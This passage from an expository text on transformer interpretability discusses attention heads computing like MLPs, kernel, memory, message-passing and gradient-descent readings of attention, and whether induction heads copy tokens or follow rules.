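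Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, take the point further by proving that attention heads can do the work of MLP layers. Many MLP neurons apply the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ to their input. A head can do so too if it attends only to its own position and to a fixed "bias" token:

1. The score of the head's own position exceeds the bias token's score by $x$, so its weight is $1/(1+e^{-x})$.
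2. The value is $x$ at its own position and 0 at the bias token.
3. The output is the weight times the value, or $x/(1+e^{-x})$.

For $x = 2$ this gives 1.76, and for $x = -2$ it gives −0.24. As in the match example, a token with a value of zero lets the head reduce its output. Here the head uses no information from other positions in the text, so it computes without moving information.

Huben and Morris can convert a whole transformer into one made only of attention layers by using one attention head for each MLP neuron. The activation function must be SiLU or something close to it, and SiLU can approximate the other common choices. The construction isn't practical. Replacing one MLP layer of the original 2017 transformer would take 2,048 heads, while each of its attention layers had eight. The construction also needs an unusual attention mask. Huben and Morris show how to build the mask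 into the weights with arbitrarily small error, but they expect such a model to train poorly.

The proof doesn't show that trained heads behave this way, but it does rule out a clean division in which attention moves information and MLP layers compute, since attention can do both. Only attention can move information between positions, though, because an MLP layer never receives a vector from another position.

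### What the word "moving" leaves out

A head adds a transformed version of the source's vector at the destination. The source keeps its own vector, so strictly speaking nothing moves. This is mostly a matter of wording. Processors have "move" instructions that copy a value and leave the original in place, and few programmers find the name misleading.

The transformation matters more. The OV circuit's bottleneck discards most of what the head could have read. If the circuit only re-encodes the rest, another matrix could recover it, so it is reasonable to say the head moved that information.

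But an OV circuit can also add information that wasn't in the text. A head in a one-layer model that attends to "keep" can raise the probability of "mind" even if "mind" hasn't appeared, because the association is stored in the weights. Researchers more often attribute the storage of associations to MLP layers, and Arora suggests that MLP layers do much the same thing as the OV multiplication, with an added nonlinear step. Function-vector heads also write more than a copy of what they read.

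It can also be wrong to credit a transfer to one head. The total that an attention layer carries from position $j$ to position $i$ is

$$T_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad T_{ij} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h$$

and later layers receive only the sum of these totals over all the sources. If two heads add 3 and −2 to the same direction, the result is the same as if each had added 0.5. A researcher can be right that the layer moved a name from one position to another and wrong that a particular head did it.

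One hypothesis in *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* was that each head in a toy memory model handled a different subset of the addresses, but the data refuted it. The paper advises against believing a claim that some head is "the lookup head" unless a causal test supports it.

### Kernels, memories, messages and gradient steps

Researchers have described attention in at least four other ways. Some are the same formula in different notation, while others hold only under conditions that language models don't meet.

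*Kernel smoothing* is a statistical method for estimating an unknown function at a new point. It averages the known values and gives more weight to nearby points:

$$o(q) = \frac{\sum_j K(q,k_j)\, v_j}{\sum_j K(q,k_j)}, \qquad K(q,k) = e^{\,q\cdot k/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $K$, the kernel, measures similarity. With this choice of $K$, the formula is exactly what a head computes before it multiplies by $W_O$. If all keys have the same length, the head even uses the most familiar kernel, the Gaussian bell curve. This follows from

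$$q \cdot k = \tfrac12\left(\lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k\rVert^2 - \lVert q-k\rVert^2\right)$$

because the parts that depend on the lengths are then equal for every source and cancel in the division, leaving only the distance between query and key. The statistical induction head, which turns counts into proportions, is a kernel smoother that counts only exact matches as near.

An *associative memory* stores pairs of keys and values and returns a value when given its key. A simple one adds all the pairs into a single matrix:

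$$M = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top, \qquad Mq = \sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot q)$$

This is identical to *linear attention*, a variant without the softmax, where each source's weight is the dot product of query and key. The matrix has a fixed size however long the text is, so the pairs interfere with each other once there are more pairs than numbers in a key.

For example, if three keys of length 1 point east, north and north-east, and the query points east, the linear memory returns the first value plus 0.71 of the third. Multiplying the dot products by 10 and then applying a softmax gives the first value a weight of 0.95 and the third a weight of 0.05. Softmax attention can sharpen the match like this because it keeps every key separate, but a single stored matrix can't.

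In *message passing*, the standard scheme for neural networks that process graphs, each node adds up messages from its neighbors and then updates its own vector. Attention fits this scheme if every visible position counts as a neighbor. Each source sends two things, $e^{s_{ij}} W_O W_V x_j$ and $e^{s_{ij}}$, where $s_{ij}$ is its score, and the destination divides the sum of the first by the sum of the second. The message depends on the destination as well as the source, so message passing covers the match example. But the scheme is so general that it predicts little about what a given head will do.

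The *gradient descent* account applies to prompts made of worked examples. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a layer of linear attention can carry out a training step on the examples in its context. Suppose the examples are pairs $(x_j, y_j)$ and the task is to find a matrix $W$ for which $Wx_j$ is close to $y_j$. Starting from $W = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ on the squared error gives

$$W = \eta \sum_j y_j x_j^\top, \qquad W x_{\text{new}} = \sum_j \eta\, y_j\,(x_j \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

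This is linear attention again, with the inputs as keys, the answers (multiplied by $\eta$) as values, and the new input as the query. The model's weights don't change, and the matrix $W$ exists only implicitly, in the sum over examples.

The equivalence doesn't extend to softmax attention. If 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, what goes with 3? A gradient step with $\eta = 0.2$ gives

$$0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$$

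which is the right answer. Softmax attention with the same keys and query, and with 2 and 4 as values, gives 3.9. It can never give more than 4, because it averages the values. The accounts also differ on repetition. A statistical induction head depends only on the proportions in which different tokens have followed the current one, so repeating the whole text hardly changes its prediction. Under the gradient step, the evidence for every token doubles.

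| Description | Exact for | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoothing | Any softmax head, before $W_O$ | Outputs stay within the range of the values |
| Associative memory, one matrix | Linear attention | Stored pairs interfere when there are too many |
| Message passing | Any attention layer | Very little about a particular head |
| Gradient descent, one step | Linear attention on regression examples | Outputs can go beyond the examples and grow with repetition |

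One reason theorists study linear attention is that it is easier to analyze. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a single block of it for this reason, and notes that variants of linear attention can perform about as well as softmax attention. Similar performance doesn't mean that the two work in the same way, as the number example shows. Text also rarely comes with each input and its answer in one vector, so an earlier layer would have to combine them, much as a previous-token head does for induction.

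Kernel smoothing and the ordinary attention formula are the same function for a softmax head, so no experiment on one could decide between them. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue that researchers can't compare explanations objectively without a formal framework, and propose judging them by faithfulness and complexity. Exact restatements are equally faithful, so the choice depends on which is simpler for the question at hand. "Movement" is simpler for tracing where a copied name came from, and "kernel" is simpler for explaining how repeated examples combine. The gradient account makes a different claim about softmax heads and needs its own evidence.

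### Copying and rule-following

An induction head copies tokens by a general rule. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again. Olsson and colleagues stress that this rule applies largely regardless of which tokens A and B are. Copying of this kind may therefore be less opposed to reasoning than it sounds, and the same tension appears in the philosophy of language models.

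In a case study of induction heads, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the part of the residual stream that records the previous token to a variable in a computer program, because its role stays the same whatever token fills it. They also draw an analogy with indirect addressing, in which a program reads one memory location to find out where to look next. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly describes induction as "(largely content-independent) copying" and interprets such mechanisms as a form of symbol processing.

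So "rule or copy" is a false choice for this head. Its output is a copy, and a rule determines what it copies.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support* (2025) proposes a more abstract version of the rule. In its tasks, random tokens follow a pattern such as ABA. An invented prompt might be "ti gu ti, la po la, mi ne", which should continue with "mi". A literal induction head is no help, because "ne" hasn't occurred before. The proposed mechanism has three stages:

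1. *Symbol abstraction heads* represent each token by its role, A or B.
2. *Symbolic induction heads* predict the next role from the earlier examples, here A.
3. *Retrieval heads* find the token that has this role in the current example, here "mi".

The last step in an induction head is still copying, but most of the computation goes into choosing what to copy. That choice depends on how the tokens relate to one another rather than on which tokens they are.

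In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either can't explain how people systematically recombine what they understand, or can do so only by implementing a classical system of symbols and rules. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat circuits that bind variables, including Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs, as evidence that transformers can learn systematic computations. They think it remains open whether this amounts to a classical architecture.

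Induction heads give some support to each side. They work on random tokens, as a classical rule would. But their matches vary in strength and can be diluted by other tokens in a long text, whereas a classical rule either applies or doesn't. When researchers tested the simple rule by causal scrubbing, it also left out much of what trained induction heads did.

Under a stricter definition, a system follows a rule only if it can get something wrong by its own standard. Millière and Buckner hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the model uses the information, and the state has a function that allows it to be mistaken. The first two conditions are easy to test on an induction head's keys, but the third is harder. When the models in Olsson and colleagues' example wrongly expected "Dursley" after "Mrs", their induction heads need not have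 misrepresented anything, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. The rule gave a bad prediction from correct information, which is different from applying the rule incorrectly.

Philosophers also have to be careful about which heads they mean, because the comparison with a variable rests on the mechanism in small models. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that many people wrongly believe researchers have worked out the mechanism in large models too.

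Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens. In the 2024 paper, they object on the same grounds to describing a model as just matrix multiplication. Saying that attention only moves information can lead to a similar mistake. A correct description of each step doesn't explain what the steps accomplish together, since two heads that each do little more than copy can together complete a pattern that neither could complete alone.
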